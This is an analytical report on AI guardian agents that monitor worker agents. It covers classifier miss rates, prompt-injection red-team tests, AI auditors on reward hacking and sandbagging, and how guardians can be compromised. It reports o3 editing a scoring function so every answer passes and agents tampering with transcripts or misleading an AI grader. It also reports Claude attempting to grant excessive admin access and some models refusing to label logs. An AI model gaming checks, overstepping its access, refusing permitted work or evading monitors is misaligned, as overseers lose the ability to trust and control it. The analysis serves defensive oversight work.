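Anthropic also had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its environment, such as whether a repository was public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is some evidence that a guardian benefits from a few well-chosen facts. Like the other figures here, these rates come from prepared attacks, not from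 an attacker who keeps adapting to the guardian.

None of these tests measures deliberate misuse by the user. The analysis of flagged sessions excluded it by counting only harm that the user had not explicitly requested. A guardian that treats the user's words as authorisation is badly suited to catching such misuse. If an employee tells the expense agent to split one large claim into five, the guardian would treat the five claims as authorised because the user asked for them.

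To catch the employee, a company needs a rule that the user cannot override. Claude Code has a hard block on sending secrets to outside services, but according to Anthropic, a user who wants to send them can switch out of auto mode or run the command personally. This is reasonable for a tool that protects developers from their own agents, but it doesn't protect a company from a developer who wants to leak secrets.

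The closest evidence on dishonest users comes from the older tests of GuardAgent, in which users asked for things their role or profile did not allow. GuardAgent let through a fifth of the forbidden web tasks. The rules were explicit and the users did not hide what they wanted, so an employee trying to evade a guardian would presumably succeed more often.

### AI auditors reading logs

Hall and Thompson tested guardians that read logs afterwards, using MALT, a dataset METR (2025) built to test the reliability of its own AI monitors. It contains transcripts of agents working on test tasks, with human-reviewed labels. Some transcripts show reward hacking or sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), and others are harmless runs for comparison. Both kinds of misbehaviour come from the worker itself, so the test does not directly show whether guardians catch misuse by dishonest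 users or outsiders.

Hall and Thompson used five models as auditors, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best of them caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In one case, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system for solving programming problems, but edited the scoring function so that every answer would pass. All the auditors recognised this as reward hacking.

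The sandbagging figure may not hold in real use. Most of those examples came from telling a model to sabotage its task and then removing the instruction from its written reasoning. A model that sabotages its task without being told to might leave different signs. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect a different prompt would have solved this, but a company that switched its auditor to one of these models without testing it could end up with no auditor.

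The auditors raised more false alarms when they tried harder to catch every case. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on the study, gives 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, which would make 40% of the flags correct. That ratio would arise if about 3% of the logs contained misbehaviour and the auditors caught nearly all of it with a 5% false alarm rate. If only one log in 1,000 contained misbehaviour, about one flag in 50 would be correct at the same rates.

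People can check only a few flags. *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, which found that reviewers at Anthropic check roughly 30 summaries of agent sessions a week. At a 5% false alarm rate, 600 harmless sessions would be enough to produce 30 false alarms. OpenAI's system covers about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but its reviews arrive about 30 minutes later, when a developer may already have merged the code.

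Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not yet suitable where it's important to catch nearly every case, but that they are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate can correct for the auditor's known errors. If r is the share of logs the auditor flags, d the share of bad logs it detects and f its false alarm rate, then:

share of logs that are bad = (r − f)/(d − f)

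For example, if an auditor with a 98% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate flags 6.86% of the logs, about 2% of the logs are bad, though the estimate doesn't identify which ones. The estimate is less reliable for rare behaviour. If one log in 1,000 is bad, nearly all the flags are false alarms, and the false alarm rate must be known precisely. If that rate were actually 5.1% instead of 5%, the estimate would be about two in 1,000, twice the true figure.

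## Can a guardian itself be compromised?

An attacker can compromise a guardian, because developers build it from much the same parts as the worker. Suppose an outsider wants the hospital's worker to release billing records. Influencing the worker would be enough if there were no guardian, but with one, the outsider also has to influence the guardian's verdict, weaken the guardian's settings, or keep the query from reaching the guardian. The added difficulty depends on how much the guardian and the worker have in common.

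### Weak points and their defences

Each of a guardian's main weak points has a defence, and each defence has a cost.

| Weak point | Defence | Cost of the defence |
|---|---|---|
| The text it reads | Withhold text that an outsider or the worker could have written | The guardian may lack facts it needs |
| The model it runs on | Use a different model from the worker's, perhaps from another vendor | Another supplier may see the data, and the model may be less accurate |
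| Its policy and settings | Let only administrators change them | False alarms take longer to fix |
| Its credentials | Give it a separate identity with few permissions | Staff have more accounts and keys to manage |
| The environment it shares with the worker | Run the guardian, and enforce its verdicts, outside the worker's reach | Reviews take longer, and another system can fail |

Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) explains that prompt injection works because natural language mixes instructions with data. It can work on a guardian for the same reason. Withholding text from the guardian reduces this risk, but the guardian may then lack the information to judge an action, as when Claude Code's classifier can't determine who owns a branch.

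Anthropic partly avoided this problem by giving its classifier a few extra facts, such as whether a repository is public. Such a fact has only a few possible values, so it can't contain a hidden instruction. A hospital could likewise give its guardian the user's role, the ward and the table name instead of the patient's notes. But the developers have to predict which facts will matter, and the guardian can't use any they leave out.

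A guardian that runs on a different model from the agent it monitors is less likely to be fooled by the same misleading input. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, recommends this in an essay published on 10 October 2026. He argues that no model should be the only check on its own work, as summarized in NDTV Profit's *AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats* (2026). Companies can already buy a guardian from a different vendor, such as Apollo's Watcher. According to Begeek's *Agents IA* (2026), a French news report, Watcher checks actions proposed by coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The buyer should ask which model the guardian runs on, because two vendors may use the same one. The buyer also has to retest the guardian whenever the vendor changes that model.

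A guardian's settings can weaken it even without an attacker. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rules allowing shell commands. This share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, but a company can go further by keeping the settings where neither the user nor the worker can change them. Anthropic lets administrators fix the default mode for a whole organisation and add blocks that users can't override.

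The drawback is that when the guardian keeps blocking a legitimate command, the developer has to wait for an administrator. Some developers may switch to an agent the company hasn't approved, which Microsoft calls a shadow agent. The company's guardian probably won't be monitoring it.

If a guardian uses the worker's credentials, anyone who steals those credentials gets access to both agents. IDM's *Microsoft Security Chief Warns of AI 'Double Agent'* reports that Charlie Bell, then Microsoft's head of security, advised giving every agent its own identity and an accountable owner. The worker's access matters too. At Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the attempt. If a company kept its guardian's settings in such an account, anyone with that role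 could presumably change them.

The last weak point is the shared environment. If the guardian and the worker run on the same machine, a worker that gains control of it may be able to stop the guardian or change what it reads. METR's investigators found at least 96 cases of transcript tampering by OpenAI's agents, so this is a practical concern. According to Clubic's *l'IA ne doit pas rester une boite noire*, Nadella's answer relies on a security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass or alter the mechanisms that limit its permissions.

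At the hospital, the guardian could run on a separate server and sign each query it approves. The database would reject any query without a valid signature, so a worker that disabled the guardian would lose its own access. This setup would slightly delay every query and block all queries whenever the guardian's server failed.

### Results of adversarial tests

Anthropic has published results from two outside companies that attacked its agents. In Apollo's test, fixes cut auto mode's overall miss rate from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but it also missed some that the old version had caught.

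Those new misses offset a good part of the gain. Suppose the original miss rate on these unseen attacks was also 12%. Out of 1,000 attacks, the old version would miss 120. The new version would catch 60 of these but miss about 18 (2%) of the other 880, for a total of 78 misses. The new misses would cancel nearly a third of the improvement, which is a good reason to repeat old tests after every fix.

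The other company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection in July. It ran each of its 72 scenarios 10 times, for 720 attempts. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as fraud or the loss of sensitive data. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Worker | No guardian | With its own guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code | 0.09% | 0% |
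| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Auto mode has the better final result, but the test provides little evidence of how well auto mode itself works, because the models resisted nearly every attack without it. Anthropic tested three models, so if each faced all 720 attempts, a rate of 0.09% means that about two attacks in 2,160 succeeded without a guardian.

In Codex, about 137 of the 720 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol alone, and about 42 succeeded when the guardian, Auto-review, was present. About 31% of the attacks that worked on the model therefore still worked with the reviewer. That is far worse than the 0.7% miss rate OpenAI reported for its own synthetic injections, though the two tests used different cases. Some of the successful attacks may also have involved actions that never triggered a review, which would be a gap in the reviewer's coverage rather than an error in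 its judgement.

The true success rate could also be above zero, even though none of the 720 attempts succeeded. Attempts at the same scenario probably tend to turn out the same way, so the effective sample size may be closer to 72, the number of scenarios. With no successes in 72 independent trials, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4%.

Anthropic commissioned the test. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, an older Claude model that was not among the models tested. Both products used the same browser connection, which left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

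These attacks were all prepared before the test began, but a real attacker can keep trying. In October 2026, a study by Anthropic Fellows reportedly found that production monitors failed to block over 55% of attacks by a persistent adversarial agent.

### When the guardian shares the worker's weakness

A guardian can't catch a worker's mistake if it makes the same mistake. Suppose 200 of every 10,000 actions a worker takes are harmful. A guardian that misses 10% of these, whatever their cause, lets 20 through. Another that misses 60% because it shares the worker's weakness lets 120 through. Both might have a 10% miss rate on an ordinary test, because the test's harmful examples may not involve the shared weakness.

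Adding more guardians helps much less when they all share a weakness. Suppose every available guardian misses the same 5% of harmful actions, and each independently misses enough of the rest to bring its total miss rate to 10%. The table compares these guardians with ones whose misses are fully independent.

| Number of guardians | Harmful actions that get through, independent misses | Harmful actions that get through, shared weakness |
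|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 10.0 |

The third guardian removes nine-tenths of the remaining harm if the guardians' misses are independent, but almost none if they share a weakness, because the same 10 actions out of 200 then get past every guardian.

This can make a less accurate guardian the better choice. Suppose a guardian based on the worker's own model misses 10% of ordinary harmful actions but 60% of those that involve a shared weakness. Another vendor's guardian misses 15% of both. If s is the share of harmful actions that involve the weakness, the two guardians let the same number through when:

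0.10(1 − s) + 0.60s = 0.15

This gives s = 10%. If more than 10% of harmful actions involve the weakness, the other vendor's guardian lets fewer through, even though it would do worse in an ordinary test. An attacker who knows about the weakness will try to raise that share.

There is little evidence on how large the overlap is in practice. In the cardiology test, GPT-5.4 repeated nearly half of GPT-4.1-mini's false alarms, but OpenAI made both models, and their misses may overlap to a different degree. Using another vendor's model probably reduces the overlap without removing it, since developers train on much of the same public text. Nadella concedes this too, according to NDTV Profit.

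Guardians could also use different kinds of evidence. Most read what the worker writes and does. Goodfire, an AI company, instead uses small classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally before it produces any text. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, says these signals are harder to fake than outward behaviour. A guardian like this might catch a harmful action that other guardians missed because its written explanation was misleading. But it needs access to the worker model's activations, which a company that rents the model over the internet usually doesn't have.

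Embroidery, another monitoring company, relies on the worker's written reasoning. Begeek warns that this reasoning may become less useful as newer techniques, including one in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, make models harder to read.

Companies that use the same guardian can also share its weaknesses. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its apps on several plans. An attacker who found a way past auto mode could then use the same method against many customers at once. If each company used a different guardian, the attacker would have to find a new method for each one.

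### Controls on the guardian

Gartner, Microsoft and the technology blogger Simon Willison each have a different answer to these weaknesses.

Gartner wants companies to monitor their guardians as well as their worker agents. IT Brew reports that the firm calls for real-time monitoring and "immutable, timestamped logs" of what guardians do. Avivah Litan and her colleagues argue that without independent safeguards, guardians could introduce new errors and vulnerabilities. This risk is serious mainly because a guardian's misses are very hard to notice. Someone may complain about a false alarm, but when a guardian wrongly allows an action, work carries on as usual. One guardian may also watch hundreds of workers, so a single fault could leave them all unprotected.

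No log is literally unalterable, but ordinary code can make changes easy to detect. It can calculate a hash for each entry, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, and include the previous entry's hash in the calculation:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function, and hᵢ is the hash of entry i. If someone alters entry 40, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. The company can store the latest hash in a separate system every few minutes, so that someone who takes over the log can't change the stored copy to match.

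An entry can be false even if the hashes show that nobody has changed it since the code recorded it. A compromised guardian that writes its own log can record a false reason for a verdict. The harness should itself record the request, the verdict and whether the action ran, and treat the guardian's explanation as unverified. A permanent log also makes sensitive data harder to delete, so the hospital might log a patient's reference number and keep the details elsewhere.

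Microsoft argues that a company should not have to trust the guardian's model at all. Nadella writes that "we need to separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". A model can recommend that a nurse see a billing record, but the access system decides whether the nurse's account may open it. This protects against the model's errors whatever their cause, whether an attacker fooled it, its developers trained it badly, or it misread the request. In Business Today's *Satya Nadella flags ‘black box’ AI risks*, he warns against "nested black boxes", in which one opaque model monitors another.

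That warning could apply to Microsoft's own Guardian Agents. Business Today's *AI models cannot be trusted* quotes Hayete Gallot as writing that agents "will collaborate and collude with other agents to reach their objectives". She was writing about the agents that guardians watch, but guardians are agents too. The product fits Nadella's principle as long as the guardian can only use powers that the access system defines, such as removing a permission. If it could also grant permissions, it would hold some of the authority that Nadella wants to keep from models.

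Microsoft also has a commercial reason to hold this view. Under30CEO's *AI Agent Security* (2026) says that a TechCrunch writer called the company's approach self-serving, because Microsoft wants customers to buy its security tools instead of those from AI developers.

Willison puts even less trust in AI monitors. According to Begeek, he prefers detailed logs of what an agent did, which people analyse with tools that don't use AI. He argues that a malicious AI may try to deceive the AI watching it. Begeek reports that agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident tried to mislead an AI grader.

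A conventional tool is much harder to deceive in this way because it doesn't interpret the agent's explanations. For example, a network log could record that the expense agent sent 500 megabytes to an unfamiliar server when it normally sends two megabytes a day to one supplier. A fixed rule could flag this or cut the connection, whatever reason the agent gave. According to Inc. Russia, Willison thinks neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had monitored its network closely enough, which suggests AI developers have neglected some basic measures.

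Security companies already use similar methods to find dishonest employees. In Computer Weekly's *Exabeam* (2025), Steve Wilson, an executive at the security company Exabeam, describes the kind of software his company sells, which looks for unusual behaviour by people with valid credentials. He wants companies to treat AI agents the same way and warns that using AI to police them may be impractical.

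Willison's approach is weakest when a harmful action looks routine. If the expense agent pays a forged invoice from its usual supplier for the usual amount, nothing in the network log will look unusual. An AI guardian that reads the invoice might notice something wrong, though it could also be fooled. Conventional tools are therefore good at catching large or unusual transfers but poor at judging whether a routine action is justified. A company can use both, as long as the AI guardian can't switch off the conventional alert.

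### Who guards the guardian?

A writer for Windows Central responded to Microsoft's Guardian Agents by asking "Who watches the watchmen?" The objection is that if a company can't trust an AI worker without a guardian, and the guardian is also an AI, then the guardian needs a guardian too, and so on. Gallot's own statement that "frontier models, regardless of their origin, cannot be trusted" makes the objection harder for Microsoft to dismiss, because the statement also applies to the models that guardians run on.

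Adding another AI guardian doesn't remove the need for trust, but a guardian that can only deny actions needs less trust than the worker it watches, because it cannot add to what the worker can do. The system that watches the guardian can have an even simpler job, such as checking that every action that ran has a matching approval. The chain of guardians can end when the last one's job is so simple that people can inspect and test it directly.

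Ordinary code can do several of these last jobs. It can confirm that the guardian is running, that its verdict is valid and that nobody has changed its settings. It can also limit the damage when everything above it fails. Suppose the payment system limits the expense agent to $5,000 in payouts a day. If the agent and its guardian both malfunction or are fooled by an attacker for a weekend, the company can lose at most $10,000.

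Code has bugs, and someone has to write the limit and keep control of it. More fundamentally, code can't tell whether a particular $400 payment is genuine. It can therefore end the chain of oversight on what the agents can do, but not on whether the guardian judged an action correctly.

Hardware can protect the guardian's code. Under30CEO reports that Nvidia has launched an Open Agent Safety Platform, supported by more than 100 companies, that isolates agents and can stop them through hardware. A worker that takes over a computer's operating system may disable a program on that computer, but it should have much more trouble disabling a separate device. The device still needs a signal to stop the worker, and if that signal comes from the guardian, a compromised guardian can fail to send it. A company could have the device cut off the worker whenever the guardian stops reporting. This would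 work if the guardian crashed, but not if it kept reporting that all is well.

People can judge cases that code can't, and Nadella wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model in the middle of a task, but people can't check everything. According to the security vendor Origin, Hugging Face reconstructed the July attack from about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. Hugging Face found it impractical to review them by hand and used AI for that too. People formally have the final say in an investigation like this, but they depend on an AI's account of what happened.

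Testing the guardian is more manageable for people than repeating its work. Suppose the hospital's staff mix 10 harmful-looking test requests into the real ones each week, and investigate if the guardian allows four or more. A guardian with its normal 10% miss rate would trigger an investigation in only about 1% of weeks. If its miss rate rose to 60%, it would trigger one in about 95% of weeks. The staff would need to keep the test requests secret from the guardian and the worker, and make sure that none could do harm if the guardian allowed it.

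The test works only if the requests resemble the attacks the guardian is failing to stop. Someone could compromise a guardian so that it allows one kind of request and handles everything else normally, and it would pass any weekly test that left out that kind. Outside testers like Apollo can look for gaps the staff haven't thought of, but they can't guarantee that they'll find them all. The hospital should therefore set the limits in its code on the assumption that the guardian will sometimes approve a harmful request.
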